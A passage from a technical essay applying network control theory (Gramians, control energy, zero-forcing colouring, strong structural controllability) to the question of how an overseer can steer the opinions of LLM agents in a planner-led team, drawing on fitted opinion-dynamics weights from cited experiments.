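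The closest evidence on the weights themselves comes from Probine and colleagues. Their model of 30 copies predicted new conversations about as well with a few shared numbers as with a separate weight for every link. If shared numbers described the agents exactly, every agent would have the same self-weight and would divide the same total influence equally among its neighbours. Neither number affects the rank in Kalman's test, as long as the total influence isn't zero. The overseer could therefore run the test from the graph alone and get a definite yes or no.

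But similar predictions don't prove that the weights are equal. Opinion scores are noisy, so a difference of 0.01 between two self-weights would hardly show up in them, yet it would be enough to make the coder and the reviewer controllable in theory. Researchers would need a more direct experiment to tell exact equality from approximate equality. They could give two copies the same history, send both the same message many times, and compare the average changes.

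He and colleagues also ran discussions among five copies of one model, but they published only each group's average self-weight, so it isn't clear how much the copies differed. Their mixed group is better evidence that combining models makes self-weights unequal. In the DeGroot fit, the self-weights in that group ranged from 0 for DeepSeek V3 to 0.42 for Qwen2.5. But these values came from a single 20-round discussion, and DeepSeek V3's self-weight was 0.34 in a second discussion with different prompts.

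### Whether prompts and roles make copies different enough

Prompts seem to change self-weights. He and colleagues gave groups of identical agents one of two prompts, and only the second included the agents' initial opinions. Switching from the first prompt to the second lowered the average self-weight from 0.34 to about 0.18 for Qwen2.5 and raised it from 0.14 to about 0.27 for Mistral Large. All five agents in a group had the same prompt, so the experiment didn't test whether different prompts give copies within one team different self-weights, but it makes this plausible. A coder and a reviewer with different instructions probably have different self-weights even if they run the same model. There is less reason to expect differences among thirty workers with the same instructions.

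Copies of one model may still respond differently to the same message if their histories differ, for example because they have read different files. Dhayalkar's finding that an agent's response depends on a message's wording also suggests this. An overseer can't easily rely on such differences, because they can change during the task and nobody has chosen them.

Creating differences deliberately would be safer, but not every difference helps. *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents* describes a program that updates each agent's belief by a fixed rule and lets an experimenter set how strongly the agent holds its starting belief. In tests with four language models, the agents' behaviour revealed the correct order of stubbornness in every run.

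However, giving these agents different levels of stubbornness would not let a planner separate them for long. The program keeps a count of the evidence behind each belief. At each step it keeps a fraction γ of the old evidence, then adds evidence from the new message and from the starting belief. If messages keep arriving with the same weight, the count settles and every agent's self-weight approaches γ, however stubborn the agent is. The four-model tests used γ = 0.7. To separate the agents through a shared planner, an experimenter would have to vary γ between them, so that some discard old evidence faster than others.

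Peruzzo and colleagues treat such changes as a design problem, in which the designer keeps the connections fixed and replaces the internal dynamics of some agents. When each agent has a single state, the replacements have to differ from one another. In the star with 30 identical workers, the designer would have to alter at least 29, because any two left unchanged would still move in a fixed ratio.

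An overseer who runs the messaging software can also steer perfect copies to different states by delivering the planner's messages to different workers at different times. Suppose the coder and the reviewer both start at 0 with a self-weight of 0.8, and the planner influences each with weight 0.5. The coder receives each message at once, and the reviewer receives it one step later. If the overseer sets the planner to −2 and then to 3.6, the coder moves to −1 and then to 0.8 × (−1) + 0.5 × 3.6 = 1. By then the reviewer has received only the first message, so it is at −1. These inputs are much smaller than the 15 and −10 in the earlier example. For 30 identical workers, the same method needs 30 different delays.

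## How far an overseer can move agents that are controllable in theory

Two agents with slightly different self-weights count as controllable, but moving them to different opinions may take messages far stronger than any agent could send. In an earlier example, the overseer set the planner to 15 and then −10 to bring the coder to 1 and the reviewer to −1, although opinions run only from −1 to 1. Kalman's test doesn't detect this problem because it only checks whether a determinant is zero. The size of the inputs needed depends on the size of the weights.

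### Control energy and the Gramian

Control energy is the sum of the squared inputs, so the inputs 15, −10 and 0 have an energy of 225 + 100 + 0 = 325. The term comes from engineering. For an overseer, control energy measures how forceful the messages must be. Because the inputs are squared, one extreme message takes more energy than several moderate ones.

Control theorists calculate the least energy needed to reach a state from a table called the controllability Gramian, W. It has one row and one column per agent, and we can build it from the columns B, AB, A²B and so on in Kalman's test. The entry for two agents is the product of their numbers in each column, added up over as many columns as the overseer has steps. In the earlier team, the coder had a self-weight of 0.8 and the reviewer 0.4, and their numbers were 0.5 and 0.25 in the second column and 0.4 and 0.1 in the third. Their shared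 entry is therefore 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.165. For three steps, this part of the Gramian is

| | Coder | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Coder | 0.41 | 0.165 |
| Reviewer | 0.165 | 0.0725 |

Pasqualetti, Zampieri and Bullo (2013), in *Controllability Metrics, Limitations and Algorithms for Complex Networks*, use the standard formula for the least energy that brings a network from zero to a state x:

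energy = xᵀ W⁻¹ x

For a coder at 1 and a reviewer at −1, this gives a minimum of 325 in three steps, which the earlier inputs achieved. With unlimited time, the minimum falls to about 64.

To move the team one unit along an eigenvector of W, the overseer needs control energy equal to 1 divided by the corresponding eigenvalue. The larger eigenvalue here is 0.477, so moving the coder and the reviewer the same way takes about 2 units of energy. The smaller is 0.0052, for a direction in which they move opposite ways, which takes about 191. Any other target at the same distance takes an amount between these two. The smallest eigenvalue therefore sets the worst-case energy, and if it is zero, the team is uncontrollable.

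Pasqualetti and colleagues also discuss measures of average difficulty. They show that one of these, the sum of the Gramian's diagonal entries, makes it easy to choose driver nodes but often leads to a choice that is poor in the worst case and may not even make the network controllable. Measuring the worst case has a drawback too, because the hardest direction may be one in which nobody needs to steer.

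### How the cost grows with the size of the team

In a chain of agents where each passes on half of what it receives and keeps nothing, an overseer who writes to the first agent needs a message of 2 to move the second by 1. Moving the tenth by 1 takes a message of 2⁹ = 512, with an energy of 262,144, and moving the thirtieth by 1 takes a message of over 500 million. If every weight were 1 instead of 0.5, a message of 1 would be enough for any of them. Both chains have the same graph, so both pass Lin's test.

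Pasqualetti and colleagues proved a more general limit for networks in which influence is equally strong in both directions and dies out over time. Let n be the number of agents, m the number of driver nodes, and ρ the size of the largest eigenvalue of A, which is below 1 and measures how slowly influence fades. The worst-case energy is then at least

(1 − ρ²) / ρ^(2(n/m − 1)), with n/m rounded up

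For 100 agents with ρ = 0.9, this lower limit is about 220 million with one driver node, 10 with five and 1.3 with ten. To keep the worst-case energy below a fixed value, an overseer must add driver nodes in proportion to the number of agents. For structural controllability, by contrast, one input is enough for a team of any size once agents have self-weights. *Energy-Aware Controllability* (Zampieri, 2023) lists as a drawback of structural controllability that it "hides a certain kind of uncontrollability when n is large".

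However, the energy needed to control a network doesn't depend on its size alone. Baggio and Zampieri (2023), in *Controllability of Large-Scale Networks*, give conditions under which the energy needed with a single input grows exponentially with network size, but this doesn't happen in all networks. *Sparsity in control problems* describes a ring studied by Bianchin and colleagues, in which one node can control all the others with energy that doesn't rise with the size of the ring, if influence is suitably stronger in one direction than in the other. The fitted weights between language models are also unequal in the two directions, so the formula above may not apply to them.

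An overseer can also limit the energy needed by dividing the network into clusters and sending inputs to every agent linked to another cluster. If these inputs make each cluster controllable on its own, they can also cancel the influence of other clusters. Pasqualetti and colleagues show that, for stable clusters, the energy then depends on how hard each cluster is to control and how strongly the clusters are linked, so it need not grow with the size of the whole network. This approach would suit a company whose many small agent teams communicate through a few coordinators.

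### When the calculation itself fails

Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, tested whether a computer could find working inputs for networks that pass Kalman's test. They generated random networks with two-way influence, an average of ten links per node and a self-weight at every node, and drew all weights uniformly between −1 and 1. In theory, one driver node was enough to control each network.

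They then chose driver nodes at random, gave each its own input, and calculated the least-energy inputs for reaching a target state. A trial succeeded if the calculated final state was within one millionth of the target. The success rate was zero with few driver nodes and jumped to nearly one when about 20% of the nodes received inputs. The jump was sharper in larger networks. Choosing the best-connected or worst-connected nodes instead of random ones made almost no difference.

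The failures came from inverting the Gramian, which introduces rounding errors that grow with its condition number, the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. With 16-digit arithmetic and a tolerance of one millionth, Sun and Motter predicted that control would fail once the condition number exceeded about 10¹⁰, and their simulations agreed. Using more digits helps very little in large networks, because each extra digit raises the limit tenfold but the condition number grows exponentially as the number of driver nodes falls.

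An overseer of AI agents doesn't need to be accurate to one millionth, and a looser tolerance would allow fewer driver nodes. However, Sun and Motter gave their computer the exact weights, whereas an overseer would have to estimate them. Suppose a coder and a reviewer each average the planner's messages with their own opinion, which the coder weights at 0.65 and the reviewer at 0.66. Both opinions start at 0. To move the coder to 1 and the reviewer to −1 as fast as possible, the overseer must set the planner to about −580 and then 380. If the overseer's estimate of the reviewer's weight is off by 0.01 and the true value is 0.65, these messages take the reviewer to 1 instead of −1.

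The paths to the target were also very long, averaging about 100,000 in networks of 100 nodes with 15 driver nodes, even when the target was only 0.01 away. This happens because agents that the overseer doesn't write to drift, as described earlier. With few driver nodes, the overseer may have to reverse this drift in many agents at once by moving the agents that influence them. But when a network starts at rest, the path shrinks as the target gets closer, so small corrections to a settled team are much less of a problem.

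In the dispute about self-weights, Sun and Motter expected the number of inputs needed in practice to depend far less on self-weights than the theoretical number does. Nie, Wang and Wang (2014), in *Effect of correlations on controllability transition in network control*, found in simulations of similar networks that many more driver nodes were still needed when the self-weights were removed. They suggest that a node with a self-weight is easier to control because it retains information about its earlier state.

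The 20% figure comes from random networks with symmetric weights, so it isn't a reliable rule for teams of AI agents. More generally, a network may need many times more driver nodes in practice than in theory.

### Why the smallest set of driver nodes can be a poor choice

The maximum matching method finds the fewest inputs that make a network structurally controllable. In *The paradox of controlling complex networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2015) applied those inputs and found that the networks that needed the fewest inputs were often the hardest to steer.

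The researchers called a network practically controllable if its Gramian's condition number was below a limit set by the precision of the measurements and the accuracy required. They generated random networks with one-way links and varied how often those links pointed towards the better-connected of two nodes. Matching required the fewest driver nodes when links were about equally likely to point either way. In that range, however, almost none of the networks with an average of six or eight links per node were practically controllable, and only about one in ten of those with four were. Networks whose links favoured one direction more strongly needed more driver nodes but were practically controllable more often.

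Chen and colleagues explain this with the chains that a matching produces. Each driver node starts a chain, so fewer driver nodes mean longer chains, and the energy grows exponentially with chain length. In their continuous-time model, a simple one-way chain of more than seven nodes had a condition number above 10¹², a limit they often used.

Even among the practically controllable networks, the energy needed varied enormously. The probability of needing an energy E fell roughly as E^(−1.5). If this pattern continued without limit, a few cases would need so much energy that the average would be infinite. An overseer therefore can't learn much about one team from the average energy for teams of the same kind. Chen and colleagues found that a few extra inputs at well-chosen nodes could greatly reduce the energy needed.

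The graph can help an overseer choose these nodes. *Sparsity in control problems* reviews work by Alizadeh Darbandi and colleagues on brain networks with 90 regions. After isolated regions were removed, one input made every network structurally controllable, but the energy needed varied by orders of magnitude depending on which region received the input. It was lowest for well-connected regions that were at most three links from every other region. It was much higher when the furthest region was five links away, as with some regions that process sound and vision. Inputs to about 10% of the regions were enough to put every region within one link of an input, and the energy needed was then comparable to driving all 90 directly.

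An overseer can measure these distances without knowing any weights, so they seem a better basis for placing inputs than the minimum number of driver nodes. But a short distance doesn't guarantee easy control. In a star, every worker is one link from the planner, yet workers with nearly equal self-weights are extremely hard to steer separately.

### Messages with a limited range

Energy calculations assign a high value to a very strong message, but in many systems such a message is impossible. Motter (2015), in *Networkcontrology*, stresses that real interventions are limited in size and sometimes in direction. Wildlife managers, for example, can often reduce a species' population but not increase it. Similarly, a planner can't be more than completely opposed to a proposal.

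With such a limit, the overseer cannot reach the target for the coder and reviewer with self-weights of 0.8 and 0.4. Even if the planner stays at −1 forever, the reviewer settles at −0.25/(1 − 0.4), or about −0.42, rather than the required −1.

The limit matters even more for the team with self-weights of 0.65 and 0.66:

- coder(t+1) = 0.65 × coder(t) + 0.35 × planner(t)
- reviewer(t+1) = 0.66 × reviewer(t) + 0.34 × planner(t)

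The determinant is 0.35 × 0.34 × 0.01 = 0.00119, so the team is controllable. Suppose the coder and the reviewer both start at 1 and the planner then stays at −1. After T steps, an agent with self-weight s is at −1 + 2sᵀ, where the exponent T is the number of steps. The gap between the two agents is twice the difference between the powers of their self-weights:

| Steps at −1 | Coder | Reviewer | Gap |
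|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.320 | 0.020 |
| 2 | −0.155 | −0.129 | 0.026 |
| 3 | −0.451 | −0.425 | 0.026 |
| 10 | −0.973 | −0.969 | 0.004 |

The gap is widest after two steps, at 2 × (0.66² − 0.65²) = 0.0262, and slightly narrower after three.

No other messages can produce a wider gap if the agents start with the same opinion. The coder responds more strongly than the reviewer to the planner's last two messages, while the reviewer retains more of every earlier message and of the starting opinion. The gap is therefore widest when the overseer holds the planner at one extreme until the last two messages and then switches it to the other. Starting both agents at 1 has the same effect as holding the planner at 1 for a long time.

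A gap of 0.026 is about 1% of the scale from −1 to 1. In Probine and colleagues' experiments, the fitted equations typically missed a Llama agent's next opinion on climate by about 0.15, so an overseer would probably not even notice such a gap. Agents with more different self-weights are easier to separate:

| Self-weights of two averaging agents | Widest gap if they start together |
|---|---|
| 0.65 and 0.65 | 0 |
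| 0.65 and 0.66 | 0.026 |
| 0.65 and 0.75 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 and 0.8 | 0.96 |
| 0 and 0.9 | 1.8 |

The same limit applies to larger groups. If 30 averaging workers had self-weights between 0.65 and 0.66 and started at the same value, no two of them could ever be more than 0.026 apart. Yet if their self-weights were all different, one signal to the planner would in theory be enough for full control. Every row of the table passes Lin's test, which ignores the values of the nonzero weights. Only the first row fails Kalman's test, but the first two rows are practically the same for an overseer.

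Weak influence limits an overseer in a different way. Suppose one agent listens only to a hub whose messages the overseer sets, and its opinion follows

next opinion = λself × own opinion + λneigh × hub's message + constant

Here λself is the self-weight and λneigh is the weight of the hub's message. The constant includes the model's own bias. If the hub keeps sending the same message, the agent settles at

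(λneigh × message + constant) / (1 − λself)

Changing the message from −1 to 1 therefore shifts the resting opinion by 2·λneigh/(1 − λself). This is the eventual shift listed earlier for Probine and colleagues' nine sets of fitted weights. For two of those sets, the next table gives the resting opinion of an agent that starts out neutral.

| | Llama 3.1 on gun control | Qwen3 on vaccines |
|---|---|---|
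| λself | 0.6686 | 0.6065 |
| λneigh | 0.0041 | 0.1724 |
| Resting opinion with the hub at −1 | 0.730 | −0.167 |
| Resting opinion with the hub at 1 | 0.755 | 0.710 |
| Shift | 0.02 | 0.88 |

The overseer can move the Qwen agent from slightly against to clearly in favour, but the Llama agent stays in favour whatever the hub sends. Both agents have the same graph and pass Lin's test, yet the overseer has about 35 times as much influence over the Qwen agent. Energy depends on the square of the input, so moving the Llama agent by a given amount takes about 1,500 times as much energy as moving the Qwen agent by the same amount.

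A fitted weight as small as 0.0041 is uncertain, and a hub that is one of ten equally weighted neighbours would have only a tenth of the influence shown in the table. Simulations of nonlinear networks also suggest that weak links can make control impractical. One of the control methods in *Flatness-based control of nonlinear complex networks* (2026) had no setting that gave acceptable accuracy at an acceptable cost until the links exceeded a minimum strength.

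### What rough measurements would restore

An overseer may not need exact weights. Suppose the overseer knows only that an agent's self-weight is between 0.6 and 0.7 and that the hub's weight is between 0.1 and 0.2. The hub can then shift the agent's resting opinion by at least 2 × 0.1/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. This guarantee is much more useful than knowing only that the hub's weight isn't zero.

Bounds are less helpful for separating similar agents. If two averaging agents both have self-weights between 0.6 and 0.7, the weights could be equal, so the overseer can't guarantee a gap. If one weight is between 0.4 and 0.5 and the other between 0.7 and 0.8, starting both agents at 1 and sending −1 twice produces a gap of at least 2 × (0.7² − 0.5²) = 0.48 for any weights within these bounds.

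For larger networks, Klickstein and Sorrentino (2020), in *Controlling network ensembles*, developed a method for choosing one set of inputs for many possible sets of weights. The method samples networks from the range of possible weights and minimises a combination of the energy and the distance by which the networks miss the target. In one example, they steered a chain whose link weights could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5. As they sampled more networks, both the energy and the average miss levelled off. Inputs that used less energy missed by more, so an overseer would have to decide how much error to accept. The result depends on two numerical patterns that they found in every case they examined but did not prove in general.

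An organisation that designs its own agents might also be able to choose the weights. In *Network Design for Controllability Metrics*, Becker, Pequito and colleagues (2019) hold the connections fixed and search within given limits for weights that keep the Gramian's smallest eigenvalue above a chosen value. Prompts can change how much weight language models give to their own opinions, but it isn't clear that prompts can set this weight precisely enough for the method.

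An overseer could use test messages to estimate the missing numbers. Suppose the team is linear, every agent's opinion starts each run at zero, and the overseer sends the planner independent random messages with a variance of 1. The covariances of the agents' final opinions then equal the entries of the Gramian. A covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. If the coder's and reviewer's opinions always rise and fall together in these runs, the overseer will find it hard to move them apart. *Noise Response Data Reveal Novel Controllability Gramian for Nonlinear Network Dynamics* (Kashima, 2016) extends this relationship to nonlinear networks, which may describe teams of language models better.

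Kashima's result assumes that all randomness enters through the same channel as the control input. Language models add more randomness when they sample words, and an overseer who ignored this would overestimate how easily the agents can be steered. In a linear team, the overseer could correct for this by repeating the test with constant messages and subtracting the variation that remains from the variation in the original test.

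Baggio, Bassett and Pasqualetti (2020), in *Data-Driven Control of Complex Networks*, calculate the control inputs directly from such tests, without estimating the weights first. For a linear network without noise, the number of independent test runs needed to find the least-energy inputs is the number of input signals times the number of steps. An overseer controlling a planner and its 30 workers with one signal over 31 steps would need 31 runs. In the basic version of the method, each run must start from the same state. This is often difficult with physical systems, but an operator can restart software agents from a saved context.

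Noise makes the method harder to use. Baggio and colleagues had to add correction terms to get the right inputs from noisy data, even with unlimited runs. For the simpler of their two formulas, they also found that networks with a higher worst-case energy need more runs to get equally close to the minimum-energy inputs. An overseer may therefore need the most runs for the teams where good measurements matter most.

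Checking a single link is much easier. Suppose an agent's opinion varies by about 0.15 from run to run, like the prediction errors for Llama on climate. An overseer would need about 300 runs with the hub at each extreme to confirm a shift of 0.02. But usually the overseer only needs to distinguish a shift of 0.02 from one of 0.88, and 20 runs at each extreme would be enough for that. Since the weights depend on the topic and perhaps on the wording, the overseer should test with the kinds of messages an actual intervention would use.

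## Guarantees that hold for every nonzero weight

An overseer who can't measure the weights can instead write to enough agents that the team is controllable for every combination of nonzero weights. Control theorists call a pattern with this property strongly structurally controllable. Mayeda and Yamada introduced the idea in 1979, and it is stronger than Lin's guarantee, which covers almost every choice of nonzero weights.

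The difference between the two guarantees matters when something pushes the weights into Lin's exceptional set. This could happen because copies of one model may share a self-weight. *Sparsity in control problems* also notes that an adversary who can alter weights could exploit the difference. To make a strongly structurally controllable team uncontrollable, the adversary would have to reduce some weight to exactly zero.

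### The colouring rule

Mayeda and Yamada's first test examined every subset of agents, which is impractical for large teams. A much faster test, called zero forcing, works by colouring the graph:

1. Colour the driver nodes.
2. Find a coloured agent that sends to exactly one uncoloured agent, and colour that recipient.
3. Repeat step 2 until it no longer applies.

This version of the test ignores self-arrows and gives each driver node its own signal. *Zero forcing sets and controllability of dynamical systems defined on graphs* (2014) showed that when self-weights can be any number, including zero, the team is controllable for every choice of nonzero link weights if the colour reaches every agent, and uncontrollable for at least one choice if it doesn't.

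In the original software team, the planner writes to the coder and the reviewer. If the overseer drives only the planner, the colouring stops at once, because the planner has two uncoloured recipients. If the overseer also drives the coder, the reviewer is the planner's only uncoloured recipient, so the colouring reaches all three agents. The overseer therefore needs to drive two of the three agents, including the planner, because no other agent writes to it.

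The PBH test explains why the rule works. A team is uncontrollable only if some left eigenvector v has a coefficient of zero at every driver node. For any agent j, the eigenvector equation is

sum over j's recipients of (weight × recipient's coefficient) = (eigenvalue − j's self-weight) × j's coefficient

If j's coefficient is zero, the right-hand side is zero whatever the self-weight. If all but one of j's recipients also have zero coefficients, only one term remains on the left. Its weight is nonzero, so its coefficient must be zero. Colouring an agent records that its coefficient has to be zero, hence the name "zero forcing". Once every agent is coloured, all the entries of v are zero. An eigenvector can't be all zeros, so no eigenvector blocks control.

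If the colouring stops before every agent is coloured, we can construct weights that prevent the overseer from fully controlling the agents. Each coloured agent then has either no uncoloured recipients or at least two. We give every uncoloured agent a coefficient of 1 and choose weights that add up to zero across each coloured agent's uncoloured recipients. We then set the uncoloured agents' self-weights to satisfy their own equations. The coefficients then form an eigenvector that the inputs can't affect.

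This construction uses negative weights, so the rule can require more drivers than necessary if the overseer knows that all weights are positive. In Jia and colleagues' earlier example with three leaders and three followers, the colouring stops immediately because each leader has two uncoloured recipients, but the network is controllable for every choice of positive weights.

### How one extra link can remove the guarantee

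Adding a link never increases the number of inputs that Lin's theorem requires, but it can increase the number of drivers needed for the stronger guarantee. Suppose the planner writes to the coder, the coder to the tester and the tester to the reviewer. The planner alone can colour this chain, one agent at a time. If the planner also writes to the reviewer, it has two uncoloured recipients, so it cannot colour either one and the colouring stops.

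The weights that make this larger team uncontrollable needn't look unusual:

- coder(t+1) = 0.7 × coder(t) + 0.2 × planner(t)
- tester(t+1) = 0.3 × tester(t) + 0.2 × coder(t)
- reviewer(t+1) = 0.5 × reviewer(t) + 0.2 × tester(t) + 0.2 × planner(t)

The reviewer's score plus the tester's score minus the coder's score halves at every step, whatever the overseer sends to the planner. All the weights are positive and the three self-weights are different, so an overseer who checked only for identical agents would miss the problem. The guarantee holds again if the overseer also sends input to any one of the other agents.

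Without self-weights, the planner alone was enough whatever the nonzero weights were, even with the extra link. So whether the guarantee holds can depend on what the overseer knows about self-weights.

### What changes when the overseer knows who has a self-weight

*Zero forcing number, constrained matchings and strong structural controllability* (Trefois and Delvenne, 2014) gives a rule for teams in which the overseer knows which agents have self-weights but not the values of those weights. Under this rule, even an uncoloured agent can colour its only uncoloured recipient, which may be itself. The overseer runs the colouring once for an eigenvalue of zero and once for nonzero eigenvalues, and the team must pass both times.

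The coder and the reviewer show why this takes two runs. Neither sends to anyone else, so the eigenvector equation for each of them reduces to

(self-weight − eigenvalue) × coefficient = 0

If the eigenvalue is zero, an agent with a self-weight must have a zero coefficient, so it can colour itself. If the eigenvalue isn't zero, an agent without a self-weight can colour itself, but an agent with one can't, because its self-weight might equal the eigenvalue.

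With the planner as the only driver, the results match the determinants worked out earlier:

| Who has a self-weight | Eigenvalue zero | Nonzero eigenvalues | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fails | Passes | 0 |
| Only the reviewer | Passes | Passes | c1·c2·s2 |
| Both | Passes | Fails | c1·c2·(s2 − s1) |

Trefois and Delvenne also prove that if every agent has a nonzero self-weight, the overseer needs the same drivers as when self-weights can be anything. Knowing that all the agents remember something therefore doesn't let the overseer use fewer drivers.

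Knowing roughly how much the agents remember can reduce the number of drivers needed. *Modal Strong Structural Controllability for Networks with Dynamical Nodes* (Mousavi, Kouvelas and Johansson, 2021) adapts the colouring for when the overseer knows that some self-weights lie within certain limits. Suppose the coder's self-weight is between 0.6 and 0.7 and the reviewer's is between 0.2 and 0.3. The reviewer can colour itself for an eigenvalue in the coder's range, and the coder can colour itself for any other. The planner then colours whichever of the two is left, so one driver is enough. To control 30 workers through one planner in this way, however, the overseer would need 30 ranges that don't overlap.

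An overseer might settle for being able to bring a team back to rest eventually, rather than to any state. *A Unifying Framework for Strong Structural Controllability* (Jia, van Waarde and colleagues, 2019) proves that, in continuous time, a pattern guarantees this for every choice of weights exactly when it guarantees full control for every choice. If the coder and the reviewer share a self-weight of 1.1, for example, a gap that the planner can't affect grows by 10% at each step. But if the overseer knows that both self-weights are below 1, the gap shrinks by itself and no second driver is needed. The self-weights fitted to conversations were well below 1, so this result is probably too pessimistic for teams like those.

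### How many agents the overseer must drive

The stronger guarantee can require the overseer to drive many more agents. Suppose a planner sends messages to 30 workers that don't reply. The planner can colour only one worker, and only after the overseer has coloured the other 29, so the overseer must drive the planner and 29 workers, or 30 of the 31 agents. With free self-weights, driving only the planner is enough for the weaker guarantee in Lin's theorem.

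The higher number equals the number of signals that Zhao and colleagues' formula gave for 30 workers with the same self-weight, so a developer could easily build the worst case. If the workers report back to the planner, 29 drivers are enough, because any driven worker colours the planner.

The colouring rule gives these numbers for other teams of 31 agents whose self-weights can be anything:

| Arrangement | Drivers for almost every weight | Drivers for every nonzero weight |
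|---|---|---|
| One-way chain | 1 | 1 |
| One-way ring | 1 | 1 |
| Two-way ring | 1 | 2, next to each other |
| Planner with 30 silent workers | 1 | 30 |
| Everyone messages everyone | 1 | 30 |

Chains require direct control of few agents because each agent has only one new recipient to colour, while hubs require direct control of more because a hub can colour only one of its many recipients.

Dense networks need few inputs under Lin's theorem but many drivers for the stronger guarantee. *Zero forcing number of graphs* (2017) studied graphs picked with equal probability from all possible graphs, so about half of all pairs of nodes were linked. In a typical large graph of this kind, the smallest successful starting set contains almost every node.

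In *Minimize Control Inputs for Strong Structural Controllability Using Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Guo and Jin (2024) also found that the share of nodes they had to drive in random networks rose quickly with the average number of links per node, approaching 100%. In a network of 180 Twitter users discussing feminism, with about 1,000 links, they found a set of 83 drivers, or 46% of the users. For a random network with as many links per node, Liu and colleagues' formula suggests that fewer than 1% of nodes would need their own input.

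The 83 drivers averaged 1.05 incoming links, compared with 5.44 for all users. Zou and colleagues explain that driving a well-connected node may control only that node, because it has too many recipients to colour any of them. An overseer who added inputs at the hubs would therefore gain little control.

The time needed to check a proposed set of drivers grows at most with the square of the number of agents, but finding the smallest set is NP-hard. Trefois and Delvenne show that the smallest set can be found quickly for two-way networks without loops when every agent has a self-weight. For other networks, researchers use approximate methods. Zou and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose drivers one at a time. On random networks, it found smaller sets than a simple rule based on link counts, except in one case, where they tied. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for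 Minimum Zero-Forcing Sets* (2026) takes a similar approach.

These methods can't give a false guarantee as long as the overseer runs the colouring on the result. At worst, they select more drivers than necessary.

### Agents that stay controllable when the team does not

*Sparsity in control problems* explains that even if the overseer has too few drivers to guarantee full control, it can steer at least as many independent directions as there are coloured agents, for every choice of nonzero weights. The number it can always steer may be higher than this count. When only the planner of the 30-worker team is driven, the colouring reaches only one agent, but the overseer can always steer at least two independent directions.

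An overseer who knows only how many directions are controllable doesn't know which agents are under control, and may care much more about the agent that can publish code than about the others. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Subspaces in Structured Networks of Hierarchical Directed Acyclic Graphs*, define a class of nodes that stay individually controllable for every choice of nonzero weights. By their test, a node belongs to this class if giving it its own input would not increase the number of directions the overseer is guaranteed to control.

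Suppose the planner writes to the coder and the reviewer, and both write to a release agent that publishes the code. No agent has a self-weight, and the overseer drives only the planner. *Fixed Node Determination and Analysis in Directed Acyclic Graphs of Structured Networks* (Park, Kim and Ahn, 2024) gives a weaker version of the guarantee that holds for almost all weights. For networks without loops and with a single driver, the paper sorts the nodes into layers by repeatedly removing those that receive nothing from the nodes that remain. A node has the weaker guarantee exactly when it is alone in its layer. The release agent is alone in the third layer, so it has this guarantee.

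This network doesn't qualify for the stronger guarantee. The planner might influence the coder with weight 0.5 and the reviewer with weight −0.5, because the reviewer becomes more sceptical when the planner pushes harder. If the release agent gives both a weight of 0.4, the planner's total effect on it is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.4 × (−0.5) = 0, so the overseer can't influence the release agent.

If only the coder writes to the release agent, nothing can cancel the planner's influence. The overseer can then always set the release agent's state, but it still can't set the coder and the reviewer separately. But the reviewer no longer influences the release. The design also relies on the absence of self-weights. If the reviewer and the release agent remember their earlier states equally well, the overseer may be unable to set the release agent independently of the reviewer.

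Park and colleagues suggest giving essential tasks to nodes that are always controllable. Finding these nodes requires knowing the exact number of guaranteed directions, which nobody knows how to calculate for networks in general. They solve the problem for hierarchies in which each layer sends only to the next. Many teams of AI agents aren't organized this way, because workers report back to the agents that instructed them.

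### Agents with several state variables

In a matrix-weighted network, several numbers describe each agent, and each link has a table of weights showing how each of the sender's numbers affects each of the recipient's. For example, a planner's message could change both a coder's confidence in the plan and how thoroughly it tests its code.

The colouring argument still works if the overseer can set all of each driver's numbers and every link's table is invertible, meaning that every nonzero combination of the recipient's numbers responds to some change in the sender's. This is a strong condition. It fails if the planner's messages affect the coder's confidence but not its thoroughness. The overseer can instead treat each number as a separate node, as before. Mousavi and colleagues study networks of this kind. Their colouring can certify control for agents with several numbers, but they prove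 that it is exact only for agents with one.

Zhao (2026), in *On the Strong Structural Controllability of Matrix-Weighted Networks*, shows that the number of directions the overseer is guaranteed to control is at most the number of groups times the number of values per agent. This limit comes from weights that make agents in the same group respond identically to every other group. A planner with 30 identical workers forms two groups, so if each agent has three values, the overseer is guaranteed to control at most 6 of the 93 directions.

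Zhao also gives a lower limit, based on how many steps an input needs to reach the farthest agent. The proof assumes that influences arriving by different routes don't cancel. They can cancel when some weights are negative, as they do at the release agent.

*On Leader Selection for Strong Structural Controllability in Matrix-Weighted Networks*, a companion paper from July 2026, gives a procedure for choosing which agents to drive. The procedure first splits the links into layers according to how they act on the agents' numbers. In each layer, it chooses a driver in every group that receives nothing from outside. It then gives each driver its own label and repeatedly relabels the other agents based on the labels of the agents that link to them. The procedure cannot distinguish agents that still share a label, so it adds drivers until every agent has a different one.

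The paper proposes three ways to choose the added drivers:

- a fast method picks the agent with the most outgoing links from a group that shares a label;
- a slower method tries every candidate and picks the one that creates the most new groups;
- a third method favours candidates that split the agents into groups of similar size.

For a two-way ring of six agents, the third method chooses two neighbours as drivers, and the colouring rule gives the same answer. Two drivers on opposite sides would leave the ring symmetric about the line between them.

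Despite its title, the paper establishes only Lin's kind of guarantee, not one for every choice of weights. It describes strong structural controllability as holding for almost all weights, and its main proof dismisses exact cancellations because the weights that produce them have volume zero.

In one of the paper's examples, agent 1 feeds agents 2, 3 and 4, which pass signals on to four others, and the paper selects agents 1 and 2 as drivers. Agents 3 and 4 receive signals only from agent 1 and have the same internal dynamics. If agent 1 influences both equally, no input to the drivers can affect the difference between them. To guarantee control for every nonzero weight, an overseer would also have to drive at least one of agents 3 and 4.

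### Weights that change, and weights close to zero

So far, the weights in this section have been unknown but constant. With language-model agents, they may change with the topic or the wording of a message. *Strong Structural Controllability and Observability of Linear Time-Varying Systems* (2013) extends Mayeda and Yamada's theory to weights that change over time without becoming zero.

The colouring argument also works in discrete time if the overseer has at least as many steps as there are agents. Each time the rule colours an agent, it uses the weight of one link at each step, and that weight only has to be nonzero at that step. A team that passes therefore stays controllable while its weights change, as long as the pattern of links doesn't. Links whose weight may be zero need a different rule.

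The guarantee is only that suitable messages exist. To work out which messages to send, the overseer would still have to know the weights or learn them from tests. If the weights change during the intervention, the overseer would also have to predict the changes or correct the messages along the way.

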